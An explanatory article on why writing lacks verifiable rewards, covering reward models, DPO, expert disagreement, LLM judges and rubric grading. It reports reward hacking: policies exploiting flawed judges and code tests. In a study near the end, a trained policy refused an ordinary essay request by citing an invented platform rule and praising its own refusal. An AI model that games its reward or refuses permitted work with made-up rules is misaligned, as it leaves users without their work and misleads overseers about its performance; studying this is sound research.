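# Why writing lacks verifiable rewards, and how reward models trained on expert edits can stand in for them

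## Rewards, reward models and reward hacking

A large language model produces text by giving probabilities to possible continuations and picking among them. Developers first train it to imitate a great deal of existing writing. Many then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. If a user asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, one line of code can check whether the model answered 77, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a short story is good.

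Writing lacks verifiable rewards, so developers who want models to write better have to get rewards from people, or from models that imitate people's judgement. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) proposed learning these rewards from professional writers' edits to AI drafts. Such rewards are estimates of quality, and a model trained hard to maximise them tends to exploit their errors.

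### How a score trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the training step to a product of two quantities. The first is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a given output more likely, and the second is a number for how good that output was. The output becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

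The training algorithm usually scores an output relative to other outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, whether a wrong answer earns a reward of 0 or −1. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

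A useful reward for writing has to rank 16 stories that the same model wrote from the same instruction, which is harder than telling a good novel from a bad one.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes by checking an output against a known answer or a test, with no judgement of quality. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, give the usual form for mathematics:

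R = 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, and R = −1 otherwise.

Developers tell the model to put its final answer in a box so that a simple pattern search can find it. For code, a program runs the model's solution on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Lambert, who helped coin the term "verifiable rewards", recalls that his team first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a test can check code even when many different solutions are correct.

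Such a reward is hard to cheat because it depends only on the result, so a confident tone, length and flattery don't raise it. The reliable way to get the right answers to thousands of different sums is to work them out. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with rewards like this, plus a reward for following the required format, and its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company didn't use learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had found that the model being trained exploited them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

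Verifiable rewards are hard to cheat, but not impossible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an output may pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting gaps in a set of code tests. A check can also reject a correct answer, since *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that a pattern search sometimes extracts or compares answers badly. A model can also learn to rely on hints in the prompt. In an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with such hints. The model learned to copy the hint, and failed once they removed or replaced it.

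There is also some evidence that reward hacking carries over from training to other tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero exploited flaws in the scoring substantially more often. Its training had used only rule-based rewards, so exact checks in training evidently don't stop a model from exploiting looser ones later.

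These faults arise in edge cases, and the check mostly works, but writing has no such check. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1-Zero remained limited at writing despite its ability in mathematics, and the company used learned reward models for R1's general training.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

The standard substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who worked on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score every attempt. So they showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network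 learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to train new behaviours such as the backflip.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases of the procedure for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

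To get from "A is better than B" to a number, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each text has a hidden strength r, and that the gap between two strengths fixes how often a judge will prefer one text to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If story A scores 3 and story B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

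During training, the developers know which text the judge chose, and they adjust the reward model so that the formula gives that choice a higher probability. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen text preferred). This is 0.31 if the reward model already scores the chosen text 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every story's score would change no prediction. A story that scores 3 is likely to beat one that scores 2, but it isn't necessarily good. Using the formula also means assuming that one number per text is enough. If half the judges like ornate prose and half like plain prose, the reward model's scores can only be a compromise between them, and Lambert accepts that modelling preferences reduces many dimensions to one. Judges can also be careless.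 Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

Reward models differ in their inputs and outputs. A scalar reward model takes one text and outputs a number. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score. Scalar models are mostly trained on pairs of texts, but they score each text separately. A pairwise reward model takes both texts together and picks the better one. A generative reward model writes a critique or some reasoning before its verdict, and may take one text or two. Jia and colleagues built one for creative writing that takes two texts, drafts criteria suited to them, critiques both, and then gives each a score from 0 to 10.

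Reading two texts side by side makes fine comparison easier, but their order can sway the result. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare pairs of texts, with each pair shown in both orders, it gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time. A scalar model avoids this bias because it scores each text separately. It also needs fewer readings for a large group, since ranking 16 drafts takes 16 readings, while comparing every draft with every other takes 120. Written critiques make a verdict easier to inspect, though Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on standard tests.

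### The drift penalty and direct preference optimisation

A reward model has learned from a limited stock of texts, and its scores become unreliable far from them. RLHF therefore usually charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. In place of the raw reward, training maximises

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to text y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so practitioners call the charge a KL penalty. If training has made a passage 100 times as probable as it was, and β is 0.1, the passage loses 0.46 from its score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring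 answers. In fiction the second would mean the same story over and over.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two stories, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. With β at 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it writes that story about 22,000 times as often. If the reward model gave the extra point by mistake, the policy with the lower β will still write the overrated story almost every time it writes one of the two.

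Rafailov and colleagues saw that the same relation lets developers skip the reward model. Solve it for the reward, and a text's reward is β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the shared term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))).

Everything on the right of the formula is a probability that the two language models already supply. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the policy until the formula fits the human choices. It trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without generating new text. Developers adopted it quickly because it is much simpler than full RLHF and uses much less compute.

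DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected text, and Lambert describes how it can do so while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to texts that no judge ever saw. In its plain form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, so nobody judges what the policy itself writes as it trains.

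### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a reward model was trained on pairs in which the better story usually had more sensory detail. Before training, the policy writes, "She opened her father's wardrobe. His coats were still there," and scores 1.2. After training, it writes, "She opened her father's wardrobe, and cedar, camphor and cold wool broke over her in a rust-sweet tide of memory," and scores 3.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference in scores means the reward model predicts that a judge would choose the second version 94% of the time, but most readers would prefer the first.

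Formal definitions are stricter. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, require that optimising the stand-in reward leads to poor results on the true one, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. Skalse and colleagues also found that, if every possible randomised policy is allowed, raising the stand-in reward is guaranteed never to lower the true reward only when one of the two is constant, and therefore useless. No writing reward will come with that guarantee, so what matters is how far a given reward can be optimised before its score stops tracking the quality of the prose.

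Real cases resemble the wardrobe example. Jia and colleagues report that writing models trained with RLHF often append long explanations of how perfectly the piece meets the request, even when it doesn't. DeepSeek-AI showed its helpfulness reward model's score rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Reward models can also hack their rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a generative reward model, when rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones, learned to repeat the same critique many times.

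A flawed reward can do more harm when it is used to train a policy than when it is used to select among the policy's outputs. Training changes the policy, and thousands of updates can make a rare trick common. Selection leaves the policy unchanged. It usually takes the form of best-of-N, which keeps the output the reward model scores highest out of N. Given 16 wardrobe scenes from the starting model, the flawed reward would pick the most ornate, but it could only pick from those 16, and the starting model seldom writes anything as overwritten as the sentence above. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N selection does.

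Using a reward model to select outputs is safer than training against it only if the selection happens once. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop in which one model repeatedly produces outputs and another judges them. Even without training, the scores can keep rising while the true quality falls. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their writing reward model in the safer way, to choose among finished revisions of a draft.

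## Why no test can check whether writing is good

A program can check an answer only if it has something to check it against, such as a reference answer for a sum or a set of tests for code. People also have to agree on what counts as passing, and the check has to use little enough compute to run on every attempt the model makes in training. Mathematics problems with definite answers meet all three conditions, but stories and essays meet none of them, although a program can check some parts of a writing task.

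### Why the conditions fail for prose

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench*, a benchmark for judges of creative writing, that one prompt can lead to countless valid stories. Researchers have often scored generated text by how many words it shares with a reference text, but this works badly when there is no single right answer. Suppose the instruction is to describe a sunset in a city, and the reference is a published passage about a crow. A superb passage about a bus driver would score far lower than a clumsy paraphrase of the crow passage, because it would share fewer words with the reference.

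Code also has many correct solutions, but tests can handle them because they check what a program does. An equivalent test for a story would check its effect on readers, which depends on the readers as well as the story. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story retelling, had three people judge 200 stories without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They often disagreed even about structure, such as whether a story opened in a settled state or in disruption. When they rated how logical the stories were, each person's ratings correlated at only 0.17 to 0.31 with the median of the other two. A correlation of 1 would mean the stories were ranked in the same order, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

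A reader's judgment also depends on what they believe about the author. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes an experiment in which undergraduates rated the creativity of collages by children and adults. Those told the artists' ages gave higher ratings than those who weren't, even when the ages were false.

Fixed rules about the text can't check whether writing is good, because a change that improves one passage can spoil another. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit AI-written paragraphs, which became the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). The writers found both redundant exposition and a lack of detail. In one paragraph, an expressway "loomed above, a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape", and the editor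 cut this to "cast a long shadow". In another, the editor replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with a longer passage revealing that the character hadn't told them her boyfriend was black. A reward for brevity would favour the first edit and penalise the second.

Searching for bad phrases has the same problem. One of the writers objected to "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do, but allowed "seemed" where the action is really in doubt. A program can find the word, but judging whether the doubt belongs there requires understanding the scene. Chakrabarty and colleagues also identified grammatical patterns that the AI paragraphs overused. The writers edited phrases like "a sense of wonder and" 54% of the time, and phrases in four other patterns between 27% and 45% of the time. If leaving a phrase alone counts as approving it, banning even the most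 frequently edited pattern would overrule the writers 46% of the time.

That leaves expert readers, who are slow and expensive. *RAVEL* (2026), which evaluates text written by language models, paid $10 for every nine texts an expert scored. At that price, scoring 16 stories for each of 10,000 prompts would cost about $178,000. Training would have to wait for the scores, and the next version of the model would write new stories that needed scoring too.

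### What a program can check

A program can count words, confirm that a text has the right format, and search for required or forbidden words. It can't tell whether an image is fresh or whether a line of dialogue sounds like something a person would say. Imagine that a user asks for a scene of 40 to 60 words about a ferryman's last crossing. The scene must be in the past tense, include a thermos and some dialogue, and avoid the word "sad". A model might write:

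> Tom was a ferryman. It was his last crossing, and he felt many emotions. He had a thermos. "This is my last crossing," he said. The passengers felt emotions too. The water was like a mirror of his life. He thought about the past and the future. Then the crossing ended, and a new chapter began.

This is 56 words long and meets every requirement. So does this version, at 58 words:

> Tom cut the engine early and let the current bring them in. Nobody on board noticed. At the landing he poured the last of the thermos over the side, then held the rope for a man with a bicycle. "Same time tomorrow?" the man asked. Tom looked up at the new bridge. "I'd bring a coat," he said.

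Most readers would prefer the second version, but the checks give both the same score, so a model trained on them would not learn to prefer it. Adding more checks can make the scoring worse. If the developer also searched for the words "last crossing", only the first version would pass, because the second lets the reader infer that the crossing is the last. Some developers therefore combine such checks with a learned quality score.

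Real readers' choices show the same gap. One *LitBench* prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, and readers on the discussion site Reddit voted on the results. In the story they preferred, a singer's triumphant concert turns out to be taking place in the shower. In the other, Satan finally defeats God, and the last line places the scene in an asylum. Both stories meet the word limit and have a twist. The winner slips between past and present tense, which a program could have penalized. Fein and colleagues read 50 such pairs closely and found grammatical errors and incoherence in some of the losing stories, but these flaws didn't generally distinguish the losers from the winners. Many of the losers felt dry or were hard to finish.

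### How far experts agree

If experts agreed closely, developers could use their consensus as the missing reference answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of their writers to rank an AI-written paragraph, a version edited by another professional, and a version edited by an AI. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets without knowing how the versions differed. The professional's version came first 65% of the time, and the AI original came last 60% of the time. Random ranking would give 33% for each.

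The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, add up the ranks that each text received and see how far apart the totals are:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of judges, n is the number of texts, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each text's total and the average total. With three judges and three texts, this is S/18. If all three judges rank the texts A, B, C, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18, and W is 1. If one judge swaps A and B, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, and W falls to 0.78.

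W was 0.505 in this study, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Three judges who rank at random average a W of 0.33 because they sometimes agree by luck, so 0.505 is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't say whether they calculated W for each set and then averaged, but that would fit their average ranks, which would give only 0.22 to 0.29 if all the rankings went into a single calculation. If they did average, 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26 between two experts' rankings. Two experts would then put a given pair of versions in the same order roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

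Even this agreement may have little to do with the particular paragraphs. The average ranks imply that rankings of two different sets would also have a correlation of about 0.25 if versions were matched by type. So the experts seem to have shared little more than a general preference for professionally edited prose over AI prose. That preference doesn't help rank drafts that all come from one model.

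Experts agree somewhat better about where the faults are. Three of the LAMP writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the average character-level overlap between the spans they marked was 0.57. Some of this overlap is chance. If one editor marks 40% of a paragraph, another who marks text at random will land inside those marks 40% of the time. When overlap counted only if the editors also chose the same fault from a list of seven, the average fell to 0.23.

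All three editors objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, and the third called it redundant exposition. One changed it to "The numbers stared back", one had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height", and one deleted it. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that both labels can be right, and that such variety is welcome because it keeps edited prose from all sounding alike. But a checker that accepted only one of these edits would have rejected the other two.

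Numerical scores are also hard to compare, because people use scales differently. The LAMP writers rated each paragraph from 1 to 10 before editing it. One writer's median rating was 7 and another's was 2, although both rated paragraphs from the same pool. The researchers adjusted for this by rescaling each writer's scores to a common average and spread.

Agreement in other studies ranges from weak to strong. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a set of creative-writing tests on which experts reached a kappa of 0.41, with individual tests ranging from 0.27 to 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts who scored texts for *RAVEL* agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87 between paired scores. Their texts may have differed more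 in quality, since judges agree more easily when some texts are plainly worse than others.

Readers often disagree about how good an essay is. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers sort 300 student essays into nine grades. The readers included English teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, and they received no grading criteria. No essay got fewer than five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Some of the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness, since the researchers identified groups of readers who cared most about ideas, for example, and others who cared most about mechanics or style.

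### Agreement as a measure of quality

Psychologists who study creativity are more hopeful about expert judgement. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, which treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The judges must know the field, but they receive no training or criteria. They don't confer, they see the products in different random orders, and they rate them against each other rather than against the great works of the field. Because nobody tells the judges what to look for, agreement among them suggests that people who know a field share standards they may be unable to put into words. Fein and colleagues cite Amabile's work as evidence that there is a signal of writing quality that a model can learn.

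Studies that use the technique often report a reliability above 0.70, the usual threshold. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, asked ten published poets to rate the creativity of 205 short poems by college students, and the reliability was 0.83. This seems to contradict the low agreement among the LAMP writers. But 0.83 describes the average of ten poets' ratings, not any one poet's. Hennessey and colleagues give the formula that Amabile originally used:

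reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. For ten judges and a reliability of 0.83, r comes out at only 0.33. That is close to the 0.31 for essay readers and the 0.26 for the LAMP writers. By the same formula, a panel of seven judges who agreed only as well as the LAMP writers would pass the 0.70 threshold.

Both views fit the same data because individual experts are unreliable judges, but their judgments overlap enough that averaging them produces a stable ranking. Some evidence suggests that other people can learn what those judgments have in common. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which non-experts looked at 16 drawings along with experts' ratings. When the non-experts then rated new drawings, their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.91 on average. A reward model faces the same kind of task,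 though prose may be harder to judge than drawings.

The consensual assessment technique has limits as a basis for a writing reward. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, warn that a large panel can make agreement look better than it is. They also note that the usual statistics measure consistency and ignore differences in level, so a judge who always scores two points above another counts as agreeing perfectly. The technique's users try to measure creativity separately from technical skill and aesthetic appeal, but a writing reward has to cover all three. Because the technique defines creativity by agreement, it can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. Hennessey and colleagues accept that all such judgements depend on when and where they are made.

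### How noisy the target is

The LAMP figures suggest a rough limit on how well any reward could match experts' preferences. Suppose that in every pair of texts, 72% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts picked at random would then agree 60% of the time, about as often as the LAMP writers seem to have done. A perfect reward model, which always sided with most experts, would match an individual expert's choice only 72% of the time. It would match the majority of a three-expert panel about 81% of the time, because a panel's vote cancels some of the individual noise. The limit is higher when one text is clearly worse, and probably lower for drafts that one model wrote from the same instruction.

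Collecting more judgements can average out carelessness and passing moods, but not lasting differences in taste between judges. A developer who trains on a single score is therefore choosing whose taste the model will learn.

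## What happens when language models grade writing

A developer who can't afford panels of experts can have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade the drafts in seconds for very little money. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers for $77.81, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

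LLM judges have also done well elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 agreed with people's judgements of chatbot answers 80–85% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles, and its verdicts help to train the next version. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that models produce much better code when they repeatedly criticise and rewrite their own work. Prose is harder because the judge's taste matters more and nothing outside the judge can correct it.

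### A preference for machine prose

An LLM judge shows self-preference if it rates its own text above other text that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that already included human-written summaries. It then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who had written them. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

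All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. The models' summaries may have been better, so the researchers compared the scores that two models gave to the same pairs. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, where 0.5 means no preference. If GPT-3.5 judged the pairs the same way, it would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two scores would add up to 1. For every pair of models they added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries. No person judged the human summaries against the models', so this argument doesn't cover them, and some of the models' preference for their own summaries over the human ones may have been deserved.

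Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the one labelled as their own, though only on one of the two datasets. The researchers regard this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

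Chakrabarty and colleagues showed a model a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model's own version of a similar scene. Ernaux describes a dinner in a brightly lit restaurant in Tours, mentioning "pig slop" and resentment at the contempt shown to customers who didn't order à la carte. In the model's version, the narrator calls the meal "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model chose its own version, praising how it captured the speaker's "evolving realization" and calling Ernaux's descriptions literal. It rewarded the kind of explanation that the LAMP editors often cut.

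GPT-4o picked the better text in only 7.5% of one set of pairs that matched human writing against AI writing. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. This is only one example, so it proves little on its own.

Yang and colleagues have since tested newer models with better controls. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then corrected for its general habits using pairs in which it had written neither answer. More capable models were not reliably fairer, and some of the best at telling good answers from bad were strongly biased towards their own. However, the questions included practical ones, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the study was not a good test of literary taste.

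A newer study of fiction suggests that the bias extends to machine prose in general. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The judge, Llama 3.3, gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities, and gave the human stories lower and more varied scores. Llama 3.3 had written none of the stories, so this wasn't self-preference in the strict sense.

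The study's readers ranged from professors and researchers to laypeople, and each story got only about two ratings. Noise in their ratings probably explains part of the weak correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' on the human stories, which was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It can't explain why only the AI stories got perfect marks in every category. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but an LLM judge rated them at 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's at 2490. On the usual chess scale, a player with that lead would almost never lose.

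Model judges seem to favour AI prose because of something in the prose itself, rather than because they believe a machine wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whatever they believed a human had written, and models' preferences by 34.3 points. Judges that mark a text down for being labelled as AI can still favour AI text when there is no label. They may be responding partly to its predictability. Llama 3.3 tended to give lower originality and novelty scores to stories that were less predictable to a language model, even though those qualities should involve some surprise. This pattern didn't hold among the AI stories alone, whose scores barely varied.

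A judge's preference for machine prose affects training only if it raises some drafts' scores more than others. All the drafts in a group come from the same policy, so if the judge gives each of them an extra point, subtracting the group's average removes it. But when the most machine-like drafts get the largest bonus, the policy learns to write more like them. A judge that praises every draft equally causes a different problem, because the policy learns nothing from a group of equal scores.

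### When one model writes and grades

Pan and colleagues studied what happens when a model revises an essay to satisfy its own criticism. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then the same model, with different instructions, rewrote it. This went on for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities later graded every version by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same series.

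GPT-3.5's grades rose well above the human ones, while the human grades levelled off and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human grades either stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model, so the revisions drift towards essays that both misjudge. But another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw only one essay at a time, gave grades close to the human ones. The first judge's grades also stopped differing from the human ones by a statistically significant amount when it and the writer saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. So using the same model wasn't enough to cause the failure, and the writer and judge also had to see the same amount of the conversation. They didn't pair two different models,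 which would have tested the explanation more directly.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem, and the human grades for its essays were rising again by the end. More recent work has repeated only part of the experiment. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a model revised patent drafts for four rounds using an LLM judge's feedback, and its average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71, compared with 6.33 for revision without that feedback. The researchers caution that professionals might not see as much improvement. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers gave higher scores to research papers revised in response to LLM reviews. The researchers checked by hand whether 22 of the revisions dealt with the reviewers' complaints, but not whether the papers had improved.

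A developer can avoid the shared history by having the judge grade each draft in a new conversation, as is normal in reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, so the policy can learn the judge's weaknesses without seeing earlier grades.

### Training against judges that reason

A judge might be harder to fool if it reasoned about a text before scoring it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges stay reliable when used in training. People couldn't have graded all the outputs, so the researchers treated scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model with public weights, as the gold standard.

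They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and then practised with a reward for getting close to its score:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81.

A score that is 1 point off the gold standard lowers the reward by about 0.01, and one that is 5 points off lowers it by about 0.31. A program can compute this reward because it has the gold-standard score, but that score is still only a model's assessment.

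Finally, the researchers used the smaller judges to train three language models, and had the gold-standard judge score the results. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked it. Most of these policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

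Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers did not show which one would train better policies. The largest non-reasoning judge had an agreement of 0.88 with the gold standard, where 1 is perfect, and a reasoning judge less than a third of its size had 0.86. Yet only the policies trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold-standard scores.

In further experiments, criteria written by the gold-standard judge raised the largest non-reasoning judge's agreement to 0.90, but policies still hacked it. They also hacked judges that had learned to reason by practice alone, without imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring produced better policies than judges that wrote about 43. A plausible explanation is that when a policy produces something strange, a judge that follows the gold standard's reasoning is more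 likely to reach the same score as the gold standard than a judge that has learned only which texts get which scores.

It's also more likely to reach the same wrong score. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a high-scoring policy, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One user wanted a 350-word essay on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against what the user had requested. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

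The gold-standard judge kept giving these outputs high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to target the trick. A person reading even a few of them would have noticed that the essays were missing. The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing part of a test called Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy, based on a small 2024 model called Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and not far below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Policies based on two other models scored much lower, so training may not always produce such an effective trick.

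### Grading by rubric

Instead of asking for an overall grade, a developer can give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. The judge decides whether the text meets each one. If all the criteria describe good qualities, the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

For the ferryman scene, one criterion, with a weight of 1, might be that the last line returns to the thermos. Another, with a weight of 2, might be that the reader can infer, without being told, that this is the last crossing. A scene that meets only the second criterion scores 0.67.

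Narrow questions make a judge's decisions easier to inspect, but a policy can still exploit them when the judge credits a criterion the text doesn't meet or the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems by training policies to answer medical and scientific questions. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The other, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

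The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular points in training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

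The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or made a related point instead. Such mistakes are easy to make when grading fiction. If a criterion requires the last line to return to the thermos and change its meaning, a policy could learn to end every scene by mentioning a thermos.

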